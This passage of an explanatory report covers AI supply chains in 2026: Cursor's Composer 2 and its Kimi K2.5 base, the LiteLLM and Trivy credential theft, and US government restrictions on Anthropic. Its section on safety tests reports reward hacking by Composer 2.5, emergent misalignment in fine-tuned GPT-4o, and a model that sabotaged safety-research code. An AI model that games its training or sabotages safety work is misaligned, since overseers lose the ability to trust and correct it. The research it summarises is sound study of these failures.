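If Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2, Cursor used about three times as much on further training as Moonshot used on the original. That is far more than the light adjustment "fine-tuning" often suggests. The ratio matters under the EU's AI Act, where the computing used for a modification helps determine who counts as the developer. But it doesn't show how much of the model's knowledge, behaviour or faults came from the base model.

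Cursor's test scores are better evidence that it had changed the model. The scores depend partly on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, so the technical report lists two scores for Kimi K2.5 where possible.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
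| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

Composer 2's largest gain over its base model was on CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions that outsiders cannot easily check. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than the base did in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for the base. Cursor had good reason to call Composer 2 a different model for coding, but buyers still needed the name of the base to learn about licence terms or inherited faults.

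### What outsiders could have learned beforehand

On launch day, a business customer could read Composer 2's price and scores, along with Cursor's security pages, which reported a SOC 2 Type II certification. That certification is based on an audit of a company's security controls and does not establish where a model came from. The customer could also have asked Cursor about the model's origin, or required the answer in its contract, but could not have used any public document from the launch to check whether the answer was complete.

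Anyone who knew the name could have found more information about the model, though not everything. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists published weights, a model card (a developer's summary of a model and its tests) and a technical paper, but no training code. A security team that knew the name could also have acted on any later report of a flaw in Kimi K2.5. A defence contractor may have another reason to ask, because its own customers may restrict where its software comes from.

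An insurer would care more about how many of its policyholders relied on the same base model. By April, Cursor had more than a million daily users and more than 50,000 business customers, according to a 2026 letter from two committees of the US House of Representatives, one on homeland security and the other on the Chinese Communist Party. An insurer that asks for vendors' names could count the Cursor customers among its policyholders. But it would miss policyholders that used other products built on Kimi K2.5, as with the two banks that shared a hosting service. Heavy retraining would remove some of a base model's faults, so a shared base is a reason to investigate but does not prove that losses would occur together.

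The model's origin matters to investors because it bears on what Cursor is worth. VentureBeat argued that Cursor's valuation of $29.3 billion rested on the premise that it was an AI research company and did more than package other companies' models. Robinson's statement about a quarter of the computing therefore concerned the value of the business as well as the engineering. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) noted that Cursor raised money at that valuation in 2025. Kimi K2.5 did not yet exist, so even a perfect list of models at the time of the investment would have been out of date within months. An investor who wanted to track Cursor's dependence on other companies' models would have needed Cursor to have a duty to report changes.

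### The congressional inquiry and the later Composer releases

The two House committees, both under Republican chairmen, wrote to Anysphere on 29 April 2026 as part of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their concern was national security, but many of their requests would suit a customer's or an insurer's questionnaire:

- the models that Cursor had considered as alternatives, and its assessments of the risks of a Chinese base;
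- its internal communications about whether and when to tell users, customers, investors or regulators where the model came from;
- any security audit or search for hidden malicious behaviour in the Chinese models it used, or the reasons for not doing one;
- every company that handled users' code, with its location and ownership;
- its agreements with hosting companies, API routing services and other suppliers that could see that code.

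The committees asked for the documents by 13 May and a briefing by 20 May. Their letter also cited accusations by American developers that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had used fraudulent accounts to train on the outputs of American models. The letter contains suspicions and questions and is not evidence of a defect in Composer 2, but it shows how a dispute over a base model can draw in a company that only built on that model.

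Being open about its base model would not necessarily have kept Cursor out of the inquiry. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that the committees wrote on the same day to Airbnb, whose chief executive had already said publicly that its customer service relied on Alibaba's Qwen model, which he called "fast and cheap". A vendor that expects this reaction has a reason not to disclose its base model. By 31 July the committees had held discussions with both companies and were turning to DoorDash, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). In their letter to DoorDash, the committees accepted that companies had practical reasons, such as cost and customisation, for choosing Chinese open-weight models.

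Cursor's disclosure improved quickly. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named Kimi K2.5 and thanked its developers and Fireworks. Composer 2.5 followed in May, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* stated that it used the same base. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reported that Cursor put its own share of the computing at 85%. If Cursor counted the same way both times, its further training had grown from about three times the computing used for the base to nearly six times. Cursor still did not disclose the data for that training, as *The Batch* newsletter noted in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

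SpaceX had by then acquired Anysphere, and The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the two were training the next model from scratch, without an outside base model. In July, Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, described its release as imminent, so customers who had learned to ask about Kimi would soon have needed to ask about a different model.

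### Whether the base model's safety tests still apply

Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2.5 do not cover Composer 2, the version Cursor retrained, just as tests of the base model behind the bank's complaints tool do not cover its retrained version. The main text of Cursor's technical report discusses coding accuracy, cost, code quality and how well Composer 2 follows instructions, but it reports no safety tests.

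The training produced new behaviour. At one stage Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used none of its tools except the command line. Cursor adjusted the scoring to correct such habits. Composer 2.5 found ways to earn its score without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. In one exercise, Cursor had deleted part of a program for the model to rewrite, and the model recovered a missing piece from a leftover cache file. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools, and it published examples. Tests of the original Kimi K2.5 could not have revealed them.

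Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, but it is less clear how much of this is inevitable. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on ordinary instruction data and then sent them harmful requests. With poorly chosen training settings, about 16% of responses were unsafe. Better choices of learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), batch size and number of steps cut this to about 5%, with no loss of usefulness. The researchers identified unsafe responses by searching for keywords, which is a crude measure, but their result still suggests that a careful fine-tuning service can avoid much of the damage, and that a customer should ask for safety results from before and after training.

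Some changes do not show up in standard tests. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, retrained five models to answer more warmly. They reported error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks that included factual questions and medical advice. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard capability tests hardly changed. The hosting service behind the bank's complaints tool might well train for a warmer tone, and the bank's customers are often upset when they write.

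The most surprising results concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour well outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or praise for AI control over humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o never did so. A model trained on secure code showed no such change. Neither did one trained on the same flawed code when the requests explained that it was for a computer security class, so the flaws alone could not have caused the effect.

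Few companies would train a model only on insecure code, and the damage appears to be reversible. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This is reassuring for a company that tests the model broadly after training and finds the damage.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that came closer to Cursor's kind of work. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training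 with ordinary chat questions then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A vendor that tested such a model only in chat would have reported it as safe.

Composer 2.5 does not necessarily share these problems. Anthropic had taught its model about the cheats in advance, and it could prevent the wider misbehaviour, for example by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Cursor was also watching for reward hacking. The experiment suggests that a customer buying a coding agent should request tests of the fine-tuned model working on the customer's kind of software, with the tools it will have there.

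### Explanations and fairness along a chain

A downstream company may need explanations from its suppliers as well as test results. For example, if the complaints tool marks a letter as not urgent, the bank may have to explain why. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens when each company can explain only its own model and has to rely on its suppliers' explanations for the rest.

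They used a common type of explanation that changes an input slightly many times and fits a straight-line approximation to the changes in the output. It might show, for instance, that another year of experience would raise a job applicant's score by two points. Each company multiplies its own approximation by the one its supplier provides, following the chain rule of calculus. Because each approximation comes from a limited number of trials, it contains some error, and the next multiplication can enlarge that error. For a chain of *d* models, the researchers proved a limit of this form:

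error at the end ≤ *a*^(*d*−1) × error at the start + *b* × (1 + *a* + … + *a*^(*d*−2))

Here the errors are expected squared errors, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the models and the quality of the approximations. If *a* is 2 and the chain has four models, the limit is eight times the initial error plus seven times *b*. When *a* is greater than 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

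Simulations supported this. The researchers built branching chains of small neural networks and compared the combined explanations with those available to someone with access to the whole system. The two sets of explanations differed more as the chains got longer or had more suppliers at each stage. A person who followed the combined explanation also had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision. The networks were tiny and the data artificial, so the simulations don't show how large the problem would be in a real hiring or complaints tool. A downstream company could avoid the problem by testing the whole chain directly, but that might take hundreds or thousands of paid requests for a single explanation.

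The second case study asked whether an upstream developer's choices restrict the companies that fine-tune its model. The researchers used photographs of land birds and water birds, in which water birds usually appeared against water. A model had to identify the type of bird, and the background stood in for a protected characteristic such as sex. The training minimised the sum

prediction error + *α* × unfairness

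where a larger *α* puts more weight on treating the two backgrounds alike. The researchers trained base models with different values of *α* and three definitions of fairness, such as equal rates of false positives. They then fine-tuned each base model with a fairness goal of its own, and trained more than 10,000 models in all.

Fine-tuning could undo the fairness of the base model. But the more strongly the base model had been constrained, the more accuracy a fine-tuned model had to give up for a given level of fairness. The base developer's choice usually affected this trade-off more than the downstream company's did. A company could therefore fine-tune competently and still get a poor result because of a choice its supplier had made.

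This finding may not fully apply to Composer 2, because Cursor updated all the weights, while Hopkins and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network and left most of the base unchanged. Their experiment is closer to the cheap adaptation that a small hosting service might sell. A deployer that found an unfair pattern in a model adapted this way would need to know which base model was used before it could tell whether more fine-tuning was likely to help.

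### Tracing a model to its base

When a vendor does not name the base model, an investigator who has both models' weights can usually test whether the two are related. Networks trained from different random starting values end up with weights that do not correspond, even if they perform equally well, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and tends to stay close to them. According to Cursor's technical report, the change at each step of reinforcement learning compressed to a few gigabytes, for a model with more than a trillion weights.

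Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Shuffling a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the order of its weights but not what it does. To compare two models, the test makes many shuffled copies of one and measures how similar each copy is to the other model. If the unshuffled original is far more similar to the other model than almost all of the copies are, the two models probably share an origin. The test identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models.

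Checking a model's metadata takes less work. Most open-weight models are on the platform Hugging Face, where the person who uploads a model can record its parent, its licence and how they made it, but many leave these fields blank. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of modification were missing. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from a model's tags and its configuration file, a short text file that software needs to rebuild the network. Fine-tuning and other modifications tend to add or remove particular settings in that file.

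With the predictions included, the researchers could follow each modification in 131,788 chains, up from 31,795. The share of licence chains with incompatible terms, such as a non-commercial model with a commercial descendant, rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. The researchers see the method as a way to fill in AI bills of materials, which list the components of an AI product. It predicted a model's general type with 97.7% accuracy, but it does not predict the identity of an undeclared parent.

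Composer 2 is available only through Cursor, so outsiders do not have its weights or configuration file and can compare only its outputs with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) shows that such comparisons can reveal whether one model was derived from another. Its test checks whether a model's outputs agree with those of a suspected parent more often than with those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the family connections the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all real connections. Unlike LLMmap, which the CISPA audit used, it tests for descent from a particular model.

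The largest models in that study had 4 billion weights, while Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion, and Cursor's retraining was unusually extensive. Cursor also adds its own instructions and tools to each request, which would affect the outputs. A negative result would therefore be only weak evidence that Composer 2 did not come from Kimi K2.5, and the investigator would have to suspect Kimi before running the test. A customer that wanted proof could ask for a more reliable check by an independent auditor. Because Kimi K2.5's weights are public, the auditor could compare them with Composer 2's on Cursor's own computers and report the result without Cursor having to publish its model.

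## The LiteLLM compromise and the companies it reached

A company can know which model it uses and still lose data through the software that connects it to that model. In March 2026 attackers inserted code into LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, to steal passwords and keys. The attack did not depend on a fault in any model. Security researchers published lists of possible victims only in August, and they still disagree about how many of those companies the LiteLLM compromise affected.

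### Why gateway software holds so many keys

LiteLLM is open-source software from the company BerriAI. According to TechInformed, it gives programmers a single way to call more than 100 models, so a company can change providers without rewriting its application. For each provider, LiteLLM needs an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who copies the key can run up charges on the customer's account.

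Companies also install LiteLLM on programmers' laptops and in build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble, test and release software. According to the security company CloudSEK, these machines may also hold keys to source code, cloud accounts and live services. Malicious code in an installed package can usually read every key the machine can access. The damage therefore depends more on where LiteLLM was installed than on what the company used it for.

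### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that checks software for known security flaws. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when an intruder took an access token from Trivy's build system. Aqua changed its credentials on 1 March but did not cut off all of the intruder's access. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to put malicious code behind nearly all the published version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their pipeline, and through it the attackers obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software.

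On 24 March the attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, 13 minutes apart. The malicious code in the second ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program there used LiteLLM. A bug in the malicious code soon led to its discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a plugin for Cursor when his computer ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM, which the plugin had installed as one of its components.

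Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put it at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gave 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI blocked the releases itself, which is a reason to trust its figure, but FutureSearch also used PyPI's download data. A company that installed LiteLLM two hours after the first release would be affected only if PyPI's figure is right. LiteLLM advised users to treat as suspect any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day, more than five hours after the first release.

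### Mercor and its customers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. Mercor's customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These model developers are normally upstream in the supply chain, but here they were downstream of LiteLLM, a gateway program their supplier used.

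Mercor at first declined to say whether attackers had taken customers' or contractors' data. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of it. In August, the security company Hudson Rock reported in *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* that it had found keys for Mercor's Anthropic account and several other services among the stolen files. It also cited reports that the attackers had taken the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors, that Meta had paused a major contract, and that Mercor faced several class actions. Mercor's losses may therefore include lost business and legal costs as well as the cost of the investigation, and some depend on how its customers responded.

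### The victims identified in August

CloudSEK reported on 11 August, 20 weeks after the malicious releases, that more than 2,500 organisations were potentially exposed. Its report described 434,000 build pipelines, but CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the figure counted captured files. A single pipeline can produce many files. CloudSEK also warned that matching a file to an organisation showed only that the file had probably come from its systems, not that anyone had used the stolen keys.

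A day later, Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* described an archive of 433,909 files. Hudson Rock traced 118,829 of them, just over a quarter, to 2,488 corporate domains. The two companies were probably studying the same collection, because their file counts are so close. Their similar totals therefore only weakly confirm each other.

The sources disagree most sharply about how the files were stolen. Hudson Rock attributed the theft to machines that ran the malicious LiteLLM package. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) likewise linked all 2,488 organisations to "one 40-minute window". SOCRadar examined the timestamps in records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 of the organisations (95%) first appeared before 24 March, when no malicious LiteLLM release was yet available. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published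 a malicious version of Trivy.

| Account | Evidence | What it counted | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | Stolen files and logs from confidential sources | More than 2,500 organisations | Trivy, LiteLLM and a third tool, Checkmarx KICS |
| Hudson Rock | Archive of 433,909 stolen files | 2,488 corporate domains | LiteLLM |
| SOCRadar | Dated records for 2,188 organisations | 2,085 organisations first seen before 24 March | Mostly Trivy |
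| GitGuardian | Public build logs from a sample of 30,353 code repositories | 474 repositories that ran the malicious Trivy add-on | Trivy |

SOCRadar's account is the most convincing because it explains the dates and GitGuardian's separate technical analysis supports it. In GitGuardian's tests, the malicious LiteLLM code generally failed to collect a pipeline's secrets unless someone had set them as environment variables, which any program on the machine can read. But the dates do not rule out a second theft through LiteLLM from the same organisation. Researchers identified organisations largely from pipeline records, so they may have missed companies that lost keys from a programmer's laptop.

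The checks a company should make depend on how its keys were stolen. Hudson Rock advised companies to search their logs back to 24 March and look for the two LiteLLM releases. A company that lost its keys through Trivy on 19 March could follow that advice, find nothing, and leave the stolen keys in use. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that some of the credentials still worked nearly five months after the theft.

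Some victims may never be notified. Many of the files contain working passwords but no company name, email address or server name that would identify the owner. Where identifying details do exist, they can mislead. In one file, the programmer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, while the server names pointed to its subsidiary AdsWizz. An insurer that checked its policyholders against a list based on such details could flag the wrong company. Hudson Rock reported making more than 250 direct disclosures, about a tenth of the number of domains it had identified. CloudSEK offered a public search page but would not discuss whether it had notified the companies it named.

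### Who could have known beforehand

Companies whose own programmers had chosen LiteLLM could have known they relied on it, but many others received it through another package. GitGuardian examined 1,907 packages that used LiteLLM and found that 1,705 of them, or 89%, would have accepted a malicious release. FutureSearch found 88% in a slightly different set of packages. One of the most popular packages was DSPy, a toolkit for building AI applications with about five million downloads a month. A company using DSPy could have found LiteLLM by listing every package on its machines, including those installed by other packages, but few people would do that for a quick experiment on a laptop.

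A vendor's customers could only ask the vendor, and its answer would be no more reliable than its records. The bank could not have demanded an answer from the hosting service behind its complaints tool, because that service was a fourth party. An inventory of the finished tool's software might have revealed LiteLLM, but probably not Trivy, because Trivy is a scanner, which checks the software without becoming part of it.

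A list of model providers would not have included either program. Even if the vendor of the complaints tool had truthfully named every model it used and the developer of each, LiteLLM would not have been on the list, because it only passes requests on.

Such a list also gives a misleading picture of what happens in an outage. A shared gateway, like a shared cloud platform, can cut a company off from its main model provider and its fallback at once. The incident log of LiteLLM (2026) contains several ordinary faults of this kind. In April, a brief database problem could freeze the gateway for 30 to 120 seconds, after which the customer's own monitoring system shut it down. In July, a faulty update disrupted the reuse of earlier prompts for some customers running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, through Amazon. Their daily spending doubled or tripled, though the answers remained correct.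 Neither fault required a failure at a model provider, and both could affect many companies with the same version installed.

### Counting an insurer's exposure within a week

Suppose an insurer had set out on 24 March to count its affected policyholders by the end of the month. It would have needed four kinds of information:

1. **The malicious versions and their dates.** LiteLLM published these for its own releases at once, and Aqua published the details for Trivy. The insurer would have needed to follow both.
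2. **The policyholders that had run them.** Each policyholder could search its own build logs. By 25 March LiteLLM's website carried programs that did this automatically for two common systems, though they looked only for LiteLLM.
3. **The keys within reach of those machines, and when the policyholder replaced them.** Only the policyholder's engineers could work this out, and they needed a good record of their own keys.
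4. **The same facts about important vendors.** The vendors held these and normally owed the insurer no answer. Even Mercor, which confirmed its breach early, had not said by 2 April what the attackers had taken.

The count would still have been a range. If the insurer covered 500 companies, for example, 350 might reply in time. Of those, 10 might have run a malicious version, 280 might have searched and found nothing, and 60 might not know. Since the 60 and the 150 that did not reply could all be affected, the number directly affected could be from 10 to 220. Some of the 280 could also suffer losses through a vendor. The insurer could have narrowed the range considerably by agreeing beforehand on whom to contact at each company and what that person would search for.

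Even with an exact count of affected policyholders, an insurer would not know how many claims to expect. Only a few victims have publicly confirmed that attackers used what they stole. The European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter one of the European Commission's cloud accounts, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. On 2 July the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original theft, and SOCRadar later found a broker offering the data for sale. An insurer would therefore have to keep counting claims for months, even if few arrived in the first week. Munich Re, a reinsurer that would face this problem in its own business, is on CloudSEK's list of potentially exposed organisations.

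### Asking clients about their AI tools

Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Security Risks Challenge Cyber Insurers* proposes that underwriters ask clients which AI and orchestration tools they use. Orchestration tools, such as LiteLLM, connect models with other software. Asking this in March would have identified some clients worth calling first. But it would have missed clients that had received LiteLLM inside another package, and clients that had run Trivy, which few people would list as an AI tool. It would also have flagged clients that used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation that was unaffected.

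The article also proposes asking how clients vet software updates, which would have been a more useful question. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. A rule against installing any package less than three days old would have blocked both malicious releases, though it would also have delayed some urgent security fixes unless the client made exceptions. The underwriter would need a precise answer, because many Trivy users had specified a version by its label, and the attackers moved the labels to malicious code. Specifying the exact code by its hash would have protected those users. Asking how long credentials last would also help to estimate the size of a loss, because keys that expire within hours are of little use to a thief.

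Underwriters would also have to revise their questions after each attack. On 21 October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM again, using an administrative key that had become public in May. LiteLLM's staff had deleted the file containing the key within about three hours but never cancelled the key. This time LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, and the official Docker images were also affected. Clients that downloaded the newest official image that day were therefore at risk, although an underwriter could have concluded from the March attack that clients using the official image were safe.

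## The 2026 government restrictions on Anthropic and who depended on its models

US defence contractors had to search their systems for Anthropic's Claude models in the same spring that the LiteLLM attack made companies search theirs for a program. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War) had banned the models from its systems and from the work companies did for it. In June, a separate government order made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for up to 19 days.

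### Two designations under two laws

The ban grew out of a contract dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker that supplies the military from using Claude to answer its airline customers' emails.

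The formal decisions that followed in early March were narrower. The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic. The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets it exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and military command. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) and covers nearly all information technology, but the Pentagon applied it only to its own purchasing. *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown, says neither law restricts purely commercial use of Claude.

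Civilian agencies had the least warning. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the rest of the government, immediately suspended every Anthropic model on its shared platform, USAi. Agencies that used Claude through USAi lost access because the GSA, an intermediary, had removed it, although Anthropic was still willing to supply it. On 2 March, three days after the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to work out what depended on it and look for alternatives.

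### What contractors had to find out

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to all defence contracts. Contractors had to confirm in writing that they had complied. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and applicants had to show that no viable alternative existed.

FASCSA also works through a standard contract clause that binds both contractors and subcontractors. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used a banned product in its contract work. If it finds one, it must report the product within three business days and its plans for dealing with it within ten.

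Contractors had to check well beyond products with Claude's name on them. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) puts the contractor's question as "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" Contractors had used Claude to write code, test products and look for security flaws, and many could not tell which lines of code it had helped to write. Four trade associations filed the brief in support of Anthropic, and it names no companies, so it is weak evidence of how common these problems were. But the difficulty of tracing Claude's code is hard to dispute, since finished code need not carry any mark of the model that wrote it.

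Large contractors passed the question to their own suppliers. In April the drone maker General Atomics told its suppliers, in the *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), to check their orders and answer any inquiry quickly and accurately. By July, Mayer Brown was seeing forms that differed between agencies, and even between offices within one agency. One was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box. Others required contractors to say whether any vendor further down the chain used Anthropic, whether the finished product relied on it, and how long removal would take. Many cited the law against false statements to the government, so a careless answer could have serious consequences.

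Some large contractors required subcontractors either to certify that a comprehensive audit of their own systems and vendors had found no Anthropic products, or to attach a plan to remove those products by a fixed date. Neither option suited a company still waiting for its vendors to reply.

Suppose the vendor of the bank's complaints tool had also sold it to a defence contractor. The vendor could have truthfully reported that its main model was open-weight and unrelated to Anthropic. It might have forgotten the API relay it used as a fallback, where the commercial model it paid for could have been Claude. Even a vendor that remembered would have had to trust the relay's operator about which model handled its requests. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary software, whose end users may not realise that it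 relies on Anthropic.

The exercise produced a large set of written answers about dependence on one model developer, an unusual resource for insurers. The answers went to the government and to larger contractors, but an insurer could ask a policyholder for its copy. Mayer Brown advised contractors to certify only what they had verified and only what the contract required, so a "no" might cover a single contract and not the rest of the business. The inventory of uses behind the answer would be more useful. Mayer Brown recommended sorting it into use in contract work, use in business systems that support that work, and purely commercial use.

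A full inventory of AI models would also need to record the exact version of each. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the general commercial model, while Anthropic had a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security users. A register that recorded only "Claude" would not have explained the refusals. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem.

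### Products with Claude inside

FASCSA's definition of a covered product includes software and services with "embedded or incidental" information technology, so the ban could apply to a product that called Claude in the background. Whether it applied depended on whether the contractor supplied or used the product in performing a Pentagon contract, which left several common cases unsettled.

| Use of Claude | Position under the FASCSA designation |
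|---|---|
| A product supplied to the Pentagon that relies on Claude | Covered |
| Claude used directly to carry out a Pentagon contract | Covered |
| Company-wide software with Claude inside, used partly by staff on the contract | Unclear |
| An accounting or personnel system that supports the contract indirectly | Unclear |
| Code that Claude helped to write, in a product that no longer calls it | Unclear |
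| Work for commercial customers only | Not covered |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises the two cases about shared and indirect systems, and predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question. Removal would be expensive, but tracing every indirect use might cost as much and still leave doubt.

Customers outside defence reacted too. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The FASCSA designation did not cover that work, but the president's order to all agencies did. An investor who had estimated Anthropic's exposure from its Pentagon contracts alone would have missed the risk to this other business. In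 litigation, Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the restrictions took full effect.

### How the notice period shrank

Contractors at the end of the chain had much less than 180 days. The dates that Breaking Defense obtained show where the time went:

- On 2 April, Davies issued a second memo, nearly identical to the first, which moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September.
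- On 21 May, the Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long.
- On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors, asking them to report any use of Anthropic by 1 August and remove it by 1 September.

When the laboratory wrote, 98 of the 180 days had passed. Its contractors had 23 days to find Claude and 54 to remove it. Some had heard earlier, and news reports since February had made a ban look likely. But a small supplier could hardly begin expensive work until someone told it what its contract required. In April, TechNet had complained of the opposite problem, that some contracting officers wanted answers within days or weeks, long before the Pentagon's deadline.

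Notice of a commercial retirement can shrink in the same way. If a developer gives a hosting service 60 days' notice that it will retire a model, the hosting service takes two weeks to tell its customers, and a vendor spends three weeks choosing a replacement, the bank has 25 days left to test the replacement. A deployer should therefore ask how much notice its own contract guarantees rather than rely on the developer's policy.

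### The courts' split decisions

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, as the laws require, and the courts disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin found that Anthropic was not one. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with the company.

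On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that this did not require a bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant hostile or deceptive conduct. *National Law Review*'s analysis warns that the reasoning could extend to any software company that can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying. If so, a contractor that replaces Claude with another developer's model would face the same legal risk with the new supplier.

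The designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court's record made a rehearing likely. If the designation is overturned, contractors that have spent months removing Claude will have done so unnecessarily.

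In the California case, the Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not, and the government dropped the claim. Once Anthropic has supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask it, and any replacement goes through new testing first. A company that sends its requests to a developer's own servers has no such protection, because the developer can stop answering. The Pentagon still stopped using Claude because of its own ban, so a deployer has to consider legal restrictions as well as the developer's ability to shut a model off.

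### The June withdrawal and the contract terms that apply

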